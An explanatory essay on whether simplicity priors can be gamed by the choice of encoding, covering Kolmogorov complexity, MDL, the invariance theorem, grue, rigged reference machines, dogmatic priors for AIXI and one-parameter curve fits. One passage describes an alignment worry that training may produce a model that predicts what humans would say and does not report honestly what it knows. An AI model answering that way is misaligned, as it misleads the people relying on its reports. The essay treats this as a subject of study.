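# Can simplicity priors be gamed by how a hypothesis is encoded?

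## What is a simplicity prior, and what would count as gaming it?

A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives less probability to hypotheses with longer descriptions, typically half as much for every extra bit. It turns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, into something one can calculate. Ray Solomonoff introduced the most general version in the 1960s as a formal theory of induction, and statisticians use related, more practical methods to choose between models of different complexity.

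A simplicity prior depends on the length of a hypothesis's description, and the same hypothesis can usually be described in many ways. Here, a hypothesis is what a model or program implies about the data, and an encoding is one way of writing that hypothesis as a string, a program or a list of parameter values. The worry about gaming is that someone could raise a hypothesis's probability by changing only its encoding.

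### Five points and two curves

*Grünwald 2004 (part 2)*, a set of teaching notes for linguists, uses five data points: (1,1), (3,2), (5,5), (6,8) and (7,13). The line y = 2x − 2 misses none of them by more than 3, while the fourth-degree polynomial (x⁴ − 11x³ + 61x² − 101x + 130)/80 goes through every one exactly. At x = 10, outside the data, the line gives 18 and the polynomial gives 52.75.

Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points with distinct x-values, whatever produced them. If we chose hypotheses by error alone, we would therefore always choose that polynomial. But it typically does badly on a second sample from the same source, because it has fitted the noise in the first. Predicting the second sample well requires a rule that weighs fit against complexity.

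Length is one measure of simplicity. To find the length of the data, an analyst writes the numbers in binary, keeps the brackets and commas, and counts the symbols. An analyst who uses a polynomial hypothesis first writes down its degree and coefficients, then lists each x with the hypothesis's error there instead of the full y.

| | Symbols for the hypothesis | Symbols for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
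| No hypothesis | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Line | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 44 | 36 | 80 |

The notes' total for the line is 48 because they list its error at x = 3 as 0 instead of −2. With these five points, neither curve shortens the description, though the line comes much closer than the polynomial. With more data near the line, the savings would add up, while the line would still take eight symbols to describe.

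The count is rough because it treats brackets, commas and minus signs as if they were binary digits. Grünwald notes that a binary code that needs a comma between its codewords really uses three symbols. An accurate count in bits requires a code in which the end of each message is clear without a separator.

### Codes as probabilities

In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi's *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives an example that encodes 1 as 0, 2 as 10, 3 as 110 and 4 as 111. The message 1421 becomes 0111100, which a reader going from left to right can split into codewords without commas.

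Marking where each number ends takes extra bits. Grünwald's simplest code for whole numbers of unknown size writes k as a run of zeros, then a one, then k in as many binary digits as there were zeros. The number 80 takes 15 bits this way, compared with 7 for the binary numeral alone.

How short can the codewords be? The Kraft inequality gives the exact limit. A prefix code with codeword lengths $l_1, l_2, \ldots$ exists if and only if

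$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1.$$

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves this with a picture of the interval from 0 to 1. The codeword 0 covers all numbers whose binary expansion starts with 0, which is the left half. The codeword 10 covers the third quarter, and any codeword of length l covers an interval of length $2^{-l}$. Since no codeword begins another, the intervals do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given a list of codeword lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can cut intervals of the right sizes from the left end and read off the codewords.

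The four-word code above fills the interval completely: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Giving the number 4 a one-bit codeword and leaving the rest alone would raise the sum to 1.375, so no such code exists. Lengthening the codeword for 1 from one bit to three would bring the sum back to 1. If a code has unused room, one can shorten a codeword without lengthening any others until the room is gone. After that, shortening one codeword requires lengthening another.

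Probabilities obey the same constraint because they cannot add up to more than 1. A prefix code with lengths L(x) gives probabilities $P(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$, so a 10-bit codeword has a probability of 1/1,024. If the code leaves room unused, the probabilities add up to less than 1, which does no harm here. Conversely, for any distribution P, rounding $-\log_2 P(x)$ up to a whole number gives lengths for which Kraft guarantees a prefix code. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats code lengths and probabilities as interchangeable up to this rounding.

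A simplicity prior assigns higher probability to hypotheses with shorter codes. Grünwald cautions that this correspondence between code length and probability is formal. Someone who uses short codes for simple models need not believe that simple models are more often true, and Grünwald defends the preference for them as a good strategy for small samples.

Even so, each bit of prior has a measurable value for prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) considers a predictor that averages the forecasts of all hypotheses, weighted by their priors and updated by Bayes' rule. If the truth is a deterministic sequence to which the prior gave weight w, the probabilities this predictor assigns to wrong next symbols add up to at most ln(1/w) over the infinite sequence. For a true hypothesis of L bits, this bound is about 0.69 L, or about 69 for 100 bits. If the encoding really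 is ten bits shorter, the bound falls by about seven, but miscounting the bits doesn't change the predictor.

### Three ways to measure a description

The most general measure lets the description be any computer program. Fix a universal computer U that reads self-delimiting programs, meaning programs that form a prefix code; this is the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts:

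$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Grünwald gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001. A 43-character loop in a Pascal-like language prints it, so at eight bits a character, the string's complexity in that language is at most 344 bits. For a string of n zeros, Grünwald and Vitányi give an upper bound of log n + 2 log log n bits (logarithms to base 2), plus a constant that depends on the reference machine. For 65,536 zeros, the bound is 24 bits plus the constant. A sequence of fair coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its length. No algorithm computes the complexity of every string, so we can only find upper bounds, by finding programs that print the string.

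Solomonoff's universal prior counts every program that gives the output. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) defines the version for finite strings as

$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

m(x) is the probability that the machine prints x and halts when fair coin tosses supply its program. Suppose that exactly three programs print x, one of 10 bits and two of 12. Then m(x) = 1/1,024 + 2/4,096 = 3/2,048, which is equivalent to a single program of about 9.4 bits, so the two longer programs together contribute about 0.6 of a bit. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) restates a theorem of Leonid Levin's that limits the gain from extra programs, since it shows that K(x) and −log m(x) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Some authors therefore define the universal prior as $2^{-K(x)}$.

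For forecasting, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives a close variant, M(x), which sums over all programs whose output merely starts with x. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Statisticians need something they can compute. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, replaces arbitrary programs with a restricted code for a chosen family of hypotheses. Its simplest form is the two-part code. Choose the hypothesis H that minimises

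$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number of bits for the data D with its help. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, the second term is −log P(D | H). Choosing the smallest sum is then the same as choosing the hypothesis with the highest probability after the data, on a prior of $2^{-L(H)}$.

Suppose a string of 10,000 bits has 2,000 ones and no other pattern. Writing it out literally takes 10,000 bits. Stating the hypothesis "independent tosses of a coin that gives a one a fifth of the time" requires specifying the number of ones, which is between 0 and 10,000 and so takes 14 bits. Given that hypothesis, each one takes 2.32 bits to encode and each zero 0.32, for about 7,219 bits. The total is about 7,233 bits, so the hypothesis saves about 2,767 bits even after counting the 14 needed to state it.

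Grünwald argues that −log P(D | H) is the only reasonable choice of code length for the data given a hypothesis, but he finds no such principle for choosing L(H), the code length of the hypothesis. The same hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another. Kolmogorov complexity can also be split into two parts. *Meaningful Information* rewrites K(x) as a two-part code that first describes a particular Turing machine and then gives an input for that machine.

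### The length of a pair

Many of the disputed cases concern hypotheses with two parts, so one needs to know what a second part costs once the first is in place. The conditional complexity K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it receives x as input. The chain rule then reads

$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x).$$

A description needs to spell out recurring material in full only once. Suppose x is a record of 1,000 coin tosses, which takes about 1,000 bits to describe. If y records 1,000 new tosses, describing x and y together takes about 2,000 bits. If y is instead x with every bit flipped, a short fixed routine can produce y from x, so describing both takes hardly more bits than describing x alone.

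In this form the rule is slightly wrong. It holds only up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the complexities. To bring the error down to a constant, as *The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026) explains, one must condition on $x^*$, a shortest program for x, in place of x itself:

$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) + O(1).$$

The reason is that $x^*$ gives K(x), its own length, which no general algorithm can compute from x. Let y be the number K(x). The pair (x, y) takes no more bits to describe than x alone, up to a constant, because $x^*$ yields both. But specifying y from x alone may need up to log n − log log n further bits, by Grünwald and Vitányi's figure, where n is the length of x. For a string of 65,536 bits, that is 12 bits. According to Bauwens and Shen (2011), in *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity*, Kolmogorov and Levin proved the logarithmic version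 of the rule, and Levin later found the exact one for self-delimiting programs. Twelve bits are negligible for a model of a million bits, but they matter if someone claims that a clever arrangement saves a dozen, because the uncorrected rule can be off by as much.

### Three meanings of "gaming"

People call a simplicity prior gamed in three quite different situations.

In the first sense, someone leaves content out of the count, so the stated length is too short. For example, the polynomial beats the line if someone reports the 36 symbols it needs for the five data points but omits the 44 for its coefficients. Grünwald and Vitányi discuss the extreme case, a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one complicated string. Given that distribution, the string takes zero bits to encode, but only because its content has moved into the description of the distribution. Anyone who has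 the distribution can recover the string by testing candidates until one has probability 1, so the distribution must be at least as complex as the string, up to a constant.

This kind of error violates the Kraft inequality. If we counted only the three digits that state a fourth-degree polynomial's degree, infinitely many different polynomials would each have length 3, and the Kraft sum would be infinite. No prefix code can have those lengths, and no prior can assign the corresponding probabilities. The error therefore doesn't raise any hypothesis's actual probability, and counting the full description lengths is enough to correct it.

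In the second sense of gaming, every description length is correct under its code, but the analyst chose the code after seeing which hypothesis it would favour. In Grünwald's example, an analyst who has already seen the data adopts a code in which the single digit 1 stands for exactly those data.

The Kraft inequality does not prevent this. Given any prefix code for hypotheses, an analyst can give a favourite the new codeword 1 and put a 0 in front of all the old codewords. The favourite's codeword shrinks to one bit, however long it was before, while each rival's grows by just one bit, and the Kraft sum still does not exceed 1. But the favourite's short description is no longer evidence for it. Under a code fixed beforehand, the probability of compressing a run of fair coin tosses by more than k bits is less than $2^{-k}$, which for 20 bits is below one in a million. Under a code chosen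 after seeing the tosses, the analyst can always compress them that much, so doing so is not evidence of a pattern.

A code can cause overfitting even if it adapts only to the size of the sample. Grünwald shows this for Markov chains, models in which the probability of each symbol depends on the few symbols before it. If the code for the chains may change with the sample size, the two-part rule can end up always choosing a chain that gives the observed sequence probability 1, and so keep overfitting however much data there is. He therefore forbids such codes.

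The online exchange *Simplicity Priors are Tautological* opens with the argument that every non-uniform prior favours simplicity by definition, since one can always call −log P(h) the complexity of h. The reply is that a hypothesis of enormous Kolmogorov complexity can then be encoded in one bit, as long as it has probability one half and the code merely points to a stored copy. "Simple" would then mean only "probable". The reply is right that the word has content only relative to a language fixed in advance, but it does not settle which language to use.

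In the third sense, the designer fixes the prior in advance and counts every bit, but a hypothesis the designer did not want still scores best. The standard example comes from AI alignment. Someone trains a system to answer questions, hoping for a model that translates its world model (its internal representation of what is happening) into language, but gets one that predicts what a human would say.

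We call these the intended model and the instrumental model. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes how both can do well on the training data but give different answers to questions that no human could have answered. According to a commenter's summary under *A problem and three ideas*, the length argument is that a system that already has to predict humans can reuse that ability, which is simpler than learning a second translation from its knowledge into human language.

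By the chain rule, each model's length is the length of the world model plus the extra bits needed to specify the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the world model takes 1,000,000 bits and already includes a predictor of human behaviour. The instrumental model might need another 100 bits to direct questions to that predictor, while an honest translator might need another 5,000. The million shared bits cancel, so the prior favours the instrumental model by a factor of $2^{4900}$. Training data on which the two models agree will never change that ratio.

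Those figures are correct, so a designer who dislikes the result has to change the prior or the data. Paul Christiano's proposal in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* would change the prior. It would alter the learning process so that the complexity of honest answering can "pay for itself" by narrowing the range of possible models of humans. The probability this claims for honest answering is real only if the code lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality and the total includes the length of the condition that does the narrowing.

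## Can the choice of description language make any hypothesis simple?

Two analysts who write their programs in different languages can disagree about which of two hypotheses has the shorter description, even if both count every bit correctly. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity cite the invariance theorem, which limits how much a hypothesis's description length can differ between two languages, but for some pairs of languages that limit is enormous.

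### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two reference machines. Because U is universal, it can imitate V. That means there is a string t such that U, when it reads t followed by any program p, does exactly what V does with p. Programmers would call t an interpreter for V's language; here it is the translator. Now take the shortest translator t and the shortest V-program p for some string x. The string t followed by p makes U print x, so U's shortest program for x can't be longer than that:

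$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + |t|.$$

The same argument with the machines swapped gives $K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + |t'|$, where $t'$ lets V simulate U. Neither translator depends on x, so the two complexities of a string differ by at most the length of the longer translator. Müller proves the inequality this way in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, both for strings and for programs that describe a whole computer.

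Suppose both translators take 2,000 bits. A string with a complexity of 1,000,000 bits on U then has a complexity between 998,000 and 1,002,000 bits on V, a difference of at most 0.2%. But a string with a complexity of 300 bits on U could take anywhere from a few bits to 2,300 on V.

The order in which we fix the machines and the sequence also matters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that if we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the two complexities per symbol converge. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, as someone gaming a simplicity prior would, the difference between the complexities can be anything.

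The two inequalities together give a usable test for comparisons. If hypothesis A is d bits shorter than hypothesis B on U, then on V it is shorter by at least

$$d - |t| - |t'|.$$

A lead larger than the combined length of the two translators therefore survives the change of language. The instrumental model's 4,900-bit lead in the previous section's example would survive a move to any language whose translators total less than 4,900 bits, but a 50-bit lead would rarely be guaranteed to survive.

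### A machine with a favourite built in

Müller shows how large the constant can get. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits on an ordinary machine. Now define a new machine that prints s if its program is the single bit 0, and runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine if the first bit is 1. The new machine is universal because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit in front. Yet its universal prior gives s a probability above one half, while the ordinary machine's gives about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

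This is the same trick as the one-bit codeword in the previous section, so requiring a universal machine doesn't prevent it. The example is also consistent with the invariance theorem. The new machine can simulate the ordinary one with a one-bit translator, but the ordinary machine needs a translator that contains s to simulate the new one, and that takes about a million bits.

Enough evidence can overturn such a head start. Suppose two hypotheses each take 1,000 bits on the ordinary machine, and an analyst builds a machine with a one-bit command for one of them. The favourite now takes 1 bit and its rival 1,001, so the prior odds are $2^{1000}$ to 1, or about $10^{301}$ to 1. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two hypotheses gave it. The rival therefore catches up once the observations together are $2^{1000}$ times as probable under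 it as under the favourite, a gain of 1,000 bits. The number of observations this takes depends on how much the two hypotheses' predictions differ.

| Favourite's prediction | True rival's prediction | Average gain per observation | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the wrong symbol | Certain of the right one | Unlimited | 1 |
| 50% for each symbol | Certain of the right one | 1 bit | 1,000 |
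| Heads with 50% | Heads with 60% | 0.029 bits | About 34,400 |
| Heads with 50% | Heads with 51% | 0.00029 bits | About 3.5 million |
| Same as the rival's | Same as the favourite's | 0 | No number is enough |

An analyst who has to name one hypothesis will keep naming the favourite until those observations are in. A predictor that averages over all hypotheses does much better. Half of all random programs for the rigged machine start with a 1, and those behave as they would on the ordinary machine. The rigged prior therefore gives every sequence at least half the probability that the ordinary prior gives it. A predictor's log loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each symbol that occurred. On any data, the rigged predictor's log loss is at most one bit higher than the ordinary predictor's.

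This is consistent with the favourite's ability to dominate for 34,400 tosses, because the ordinary predictor may also lose up to 1,000 bits while identifying a 1,000-bit truth among shorter wrong hypotheses. Sterkenburg proves in general that a predictor that mixes hypotheses with weights w never falls behind a member i of the mixture by more than −log w(i), on any finite sequence. For the true rival, this bound rises from 1,000 bits to 1,001.

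Seriously harming the average requires a different machine, one that makes every hypothesis except the favourite long to describe. For example, a machine could require a 1,000-bit password before it runs any program except the favourite's. Its predictor could then lose up to 1,000 bits more than the ordinary one.

### Green and grue

The last row of the table describes Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", a problem in the philosophy of science that he posed in 1955. A thing is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has yet. The argument goes as follows.

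1. Every emerald observed so far is green.
2. By the definition, every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well.
4. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds nobody has seen. These are green on one hypothesis and blue on the other.
5. A rule of inference that asks only whether all the observed cases fit a generalisation has to treat the two hypotheses alike.

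So a rule of that kind gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green. Anyone who expects it must be relying on something besides fit.

Simplicity is the obvious reason to prefer "green" to "grue", since "grue" seems to be the longer term when spelled out as "green if observed, otherwise blue". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies the same idea to predicting the next bit after ten zeros. A two-line Python loop prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then only ones takes six lines, because it has to keep a count. A prior that favours short programs would therefore expect another zero.

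Neth explains, as Goodman had already argued, that a hypothesis's length depends on which terms the language takes as primitive. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed and green if not. A language that has "grue" and "bleen" but none of our colour words has to define "green" as "grue if observed, otherwise bleen". We can't dismiss "grue" because its definition mentions observation, since the definition of "green" does too in that language.

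The symmetry is exact for programs. We can modify any reference machine so that it flips every bit it prints after the tenth. The new machine runs the same programs and can still print every string. But the six-line program now prints only zeros, and the two-line loop prints ten zeros followed by ones, so the two hypotheses have exchanged lengths. Neth calls machines that favour hypotheses like the second "gruesome".

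This machine, unlike the one in Müller's million-bit example, is close to the ordinary one. The translator is a short routine that counts to ten and then flips bits, and it works in both directions. The two machines still give different predictions for the eleventh bit, because the competing programs differ in length by less than the combined length of the two translators. The same kind of redescription can turn a wavy curve into a straight line.

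Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that giving up formal measures of simplicity doesn't avoid language dependence. He holds that it affects any account of how we should draw conclusions from evidence, because the propositions that make up our evidence don't contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others. The emeralds example fits this view well, since even an informal appeal to "natural" properties relies on something that nobody learned from the observed emeralds alone.

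### The search for a natural machine

Most people feel that the ordinary machine is more natural than one with a million random bits built in. Müller tried to express that feeling mathematically. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate, so one might weight each computer by how easily the others imitate it. Averaging over all computers with those weights would give every string a probability that didn't depend on the choice of machine.

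He defined the weights through a random walk. The walk starts at a universal computer, which reads one random bit. The computer then treats the rest of its input as some computer would treat its whole input, and the walk moves to that computer. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal computer, the walk takes that one. The walk goes straight from the machine that has s built in to the ordinary machine. It comes back only if the random bits contain a description of s, which practically never happens. In the long run, the walk should therefore spend nearly all its time at natural machines, and the share of time it spends at each machine could serve as that machine's weight.

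Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist for the set of all universal computers. His proof uses an endless series of computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Computer Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into a fixed universal computer, so Mᵢ is itself universal. Otherwise it turns into the next computer in the series. The chance of moving on is $1 - 2^{-i}$, which approaches certainty so fast that the chance of moving on every time stays positive:

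$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - 2^{-i}\right) \approx 0.289.$$

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 28.8% chance of never returning, but the shares could be stable only if the walk kept returning.

The shares do exist for some smaller sets of computers. In Müller's example, every computer in the set has a reset word, a fixed string that makes the computer behave like one particular universal computer. But the resulting weights depend on the choice of reset word and universal computer.

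Müller thinks every attempt of this kind will fail because of an underlying ambiguity. If a set of computers yields stable weights, so does the set made by renaming all their outputs by the same computable rule, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one set to the other. Flipping every bit after the tenth is one such rule, so the ambiguity includes the grue problem.

A more modest proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The objection is fair if the aim is neutrality, but the proposal is still useful for finite data. Analysts who settle on a family of languages with translators of at most 200 bits will agree about every comparison in which one hypothesis leads by more than 400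 bits, and they can report smaller leads as undecided. The proposal excludes Müller's machine with s built in, but it may well admit the machine that flips bits after the tenth.

### Convergence in the long run

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory often reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth explains the reasoning. By the invariance theorem, any two universal priors assign probability zero to the same events, once they are normalised so that their probabilities add up properly. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, as the same data accumulate for both priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero, except on a set of sequences to which the priors assign probability zero.

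The grue example shows why this happens. A machine can favour some hypotheses of the form "zeros up to position n, then ones", but the prior probabilities of all such hypotheses must add up to at most 1, so those with a late enough switch have very little probability even when taken together. The hypothesis "zeros forever" keeps its fixed share of the prior, so after enough zeros, even a machine that favours grue-like hypotheses predicts another zero.

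No finite number of observations is enough for every machine. Someone can build a machine that favours a switch at the millionth position, and its prior will behave normally for 999,999 observations before confidently predicting a one. Neth notes that long-run convergence therefore does not resolve the short-run worry. After any finite number of green emeralds, we still have no argument for green over grue.

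The total extra log loss from using U's prior instead of V's is bounded for every amount of data. A random program for U begins with the translator t with probability $2^{-|t|}$, and after reading t, U behaves like V. So U's prior gives each sequence at least $2^{-|t|}$ times the probability that V's prior gives it, and its total log loss is at most |t| bits higher. With a 50-bit translator and 10,000 predictions, the extra loss averages at most 0.005 bits per prediction. But the bound doesn't limit how the extra loss is spread across predictions, so all 50 bits could fall on the one prediction that someone cares about.

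Neth's main argument is that anyone who has to compute predictions cannot rely on convergence. No algorithm computes a universal prior, and defenders usually answer that computable approximations will do. Neth shows that this answer conflicts with the appeal to convergence, using a proof adapted from an argument Hilary Putnam made in 1963.

Every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, which we can construct from the prior itself. The first bit is zero. Each later bit is one if the prior assigns a one probability below one half at that step, and zero otherwise. Every bit after the first therefore has probability at most one half under the prior, so the probability of the first n bits shrinks to zero as n grows. The sequence is computable because the prior is. Different priors may rule out different computable sequences, and then the theorem about convergence no longer applies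 to them.

Neth's example uses a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. For this prior, the construction produces a sequence of all zeros. Another computable prior might be certain of that sequence. After a million zeros, the fair-coin prior still gives the next zero probability 1/2, while the other prior gives it probability 1. Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior for some choice of universal machine and some limit on computation, so the fair-coin prior does too, even if one may doubt that it is a serious one.

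Defenders must therefore choose between an uncomputable prior that guarantees convergence and a computable prior that does not. One reply is that the uncomputable prior represents an agent's real opinions, and the computable approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold an uncomputable prior. A second reply is to admit only approximations that agree on what is impossible. That would restore convergence, but since every computable prior excludes some computable sequence, the analysts would have to exclude the same sequences in advance, which assumes more about the world than that it is computable.

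The dilemma changes less than it might seem for someone with a finite sample, because convergence in the limit never helped them much. The bound on total log loss doesn't depend on convergence. If two analysts mix the same computable hypotheses and their weights never differ by more than a factor of $2^c$, their total log losses differ by at most c bits on every data set. This guarantee covers only hypotheses that both analysts included.

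### When the prior also guides actions

In the cases so far, predictions did not affect the data. But an agent's actions influence what it observes, so a bad choice of machine can do permanent harm. Leike and Hutter study this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI weights every computable environment by a universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

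They note that changing the machine changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant. They caution that, for small samples, fewer than m errors are not guaranteed if the shortest program for the sequence on that machine is longer than m bits. They prove that no comparable theorem can hold for AIXI.

One of their constructions, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. A threatening environment behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior mixes the two, with weight 1/2 on the threatening environment and ε/2 on the ordinary mixture. It is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

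While the agent follows the policy, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can shift their relative weights, just as no green emerald can count against grue. With ε = 0.01, the threatening environment keeps about 99% of the weight forever. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so deviating has an expected value of at most 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01, even if the alternatives are actually much better.

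Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the built-in policy gets every third bit right, AIXI will stick to it and do worse than random guessing, which gets half right. The failure disappears if the agent cares only about its next reward, because a threat about the future then has no effect.

Their other construction, the indifference prior, scrambles the agent's actions. The machine treats the first m bits of its program as a key and flips each of the agent's first m binary actions if the matching key bit is 1. Because the key is random, the observations have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. An agent that cares only about the first m steps therefore has no reason to prefer one action to another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a third case, a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable version of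 AIXI from acting at all.

The requirement of short translators doesn't reliably exclude these machines, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural. By their figures, the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one using a translator of about −log₂ ε bits, which is 10 bits for an ε of one thousandth. The translator in the other direction consists mainly of descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. For a policy as simple as "do nothing", both translators can be short. A few bits of bias would add a few bits to a predictor's total log loss, but they can be enough to keep an agent from ever trying anything else.

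Making the agent explore more than its prior alone would lead it to is a partial remedy. Leike and Hutter cite the agent BayesExp, which approaches the best achievable value on average over time, whichever machine defines its prior. To do so, it takes actions it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and it can meet this criterion by entering a trap where its actions no longer matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the negative result for AIXI and again recommends added exploration.

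### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg (2016) concludes in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that Solomonoff's theory does not justify the razor in the way people sometimes claim. Those who present the theory as a proof that simplicity leads to truth argue that its predictors favour sequences with short programs and converge to correct predictions on every computable sequence, so favouring short programs must be a good way to predict. Sterkenburg thinks that what the theory calls simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that the data come from a source a computer could approximate.

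His 2026 chapter points out that the convergence follows from the mixture giving every hypothesis in its class some positive weight. The proof doesn't use the preference for short programs, so the predictor would still converge on every computable sequence if the weights of a 10-bit hypothesis and a 1,000-bit one were swapped.

Sterkenburg adds that one can define the whole family of universal priors without making program length decisive. He cites a theorem that generating programs from other computable sources of random bits, instead of fair coin tosses, gives exactly the same family, provided the source gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. One such source is a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. It gives a program of ten ones a probability of about 0.35 and a program of ten zeros a probability of one in ten billion, although both are ten bits long.

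A weak form of Occam's razor holds in every description language. There are infinitely many hypotheses and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so only finitely many can exceed any given threshold. Sufficiently long hypotheses must therefore have low probability. But this doesn't constrain how a language ranks any finite list of rival hypotheses, and people only ever compare finite lists.

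Recent work on neural networks offers a more empirical defence. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's parameters at random and recorded which yes-or-no functions it computed. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra unit of complexity, as measured by Lempel–Ziv compression. They report similar results with other ways of drawing the parameters and other complexity measures. They suggest that this bias towards simple functions helps explain why networks generalise well, if real data are simple in the same way.

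That is better evidence than a theorem about unspecified constants, because the compression method existed before anyone applied it to these networks. Sterkenburg accepts that the match may be important, but he objects to treating Lempel–Ziv as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity, because every computable predictor favours short descriptions under some code. He thinks the finding identifies one particular bias, and that the useful question is which kinds of data that bias suits.

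One defence therefore gives up neutrality altogether and treats the language as a statement of background knowledge. On this view, a language with a short word for "green" records an expectation that colours don't depend on whether anyone has looked. Neth observes that his dilemma poses no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who already hold that a prior expresses someone's substantive assumptions and don't expect all reasonable people to agree.

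The defence works for finite data because it doesn't appeal to a limit, but a larger advantage in bits needs proportionally stronger reasons. A language that puts grue 20 bits behind green expresses odds of about a million to one before anyone has examined an emerald, and experience with other stones and colours might well support that. Few people could justify a 1,000-bit advantage for one favoured hypothesis. An analyst who defends a language this way also cannot count the brevity of "all emeralds are green" as a further point in that hypothesis's favour, since the short word and the high prior express the same assumption.

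## Can a model hide its content where the penalty does not count it?

Instead of program length, working statisticians usually penalise the number of adjustable parameters, which are the constants in a formula that an analyst sets by fitting them to the data. A line y = ax + b has two, and a fourth-degree polynomial has five. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, discuss the two best-known penalties of this kind, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

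$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\log L + k\log n.$$

Here L is the probability that the best-fitting member of a family of curves gives to the data, k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points, and the logarithms are natural. The preferred family is the one with the lowest score.

The number k doesn't reflect how many digits each parameter has, where the formula's other constants came from or how the analyst defined the variables. An analyst can therefore put content in the digits, constants or definitions without raising k.

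### The digits of one number

Steven Piantadosi's *One parameter is always enough* (2018) gives a formula with one adjustable number that can fit any scatter plot to any chosen precision. The magazine Mother Jones reprinted his fit to a drawing of an elephant and warned that the number has to be extremely precise. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) explains how to find the number and uses the method to reproduce small colour images and a voice recording of "Hello world".

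The construction goes as follows.

1. Rescale the data so that every value lies between 0 and 1.
2. Write each value in binary and keep its first τ digits. With τ = 8, the rounding error is less than 1/256.
3. Join all these digits end to end and put "0." in front. The result is one number, α.
4. To recover value number k, counting from zero, multiply α by $2^{k\tau}$ and throw away the whole part.

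The values 0.75, 0.3125 and 0.875, which are 0.1100, 0.0101 and 0.1110 in binary, show why this works. Joining their binary digits gives 0.110001011110, or 0.77294921875 in decimal. This is close to 0.75 because the first four binary digits contribute most to its value. Multiplying by 16 moves the binary point four places to the right and gives 12.3671875. Dropping the 12 leaves 0.3671875, which is within 1/16 of the second value. Multiplying this remainder by 16 gives 5.875, and dropping the 5 leaves the third value exactly.

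Throwing away the whole part makes the formula look contrived, so Boué hides that step inside a sine. He stores each value as an angle, measured in turns, and joins the digits of the angles. A sine doesn't change when its angle grows by a whole turn, so whole parts drop out without any explicit instruction. The result is a smooth formula,

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right),$$

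in which α now stands for the squared sine of the stored angle. The conversion makes the largest possible error about six times bigger, 0.025 instead of 0.004 for τ = 8. Otherwise, the smooth formula does what the four steps do, which is to read the data back from a list.

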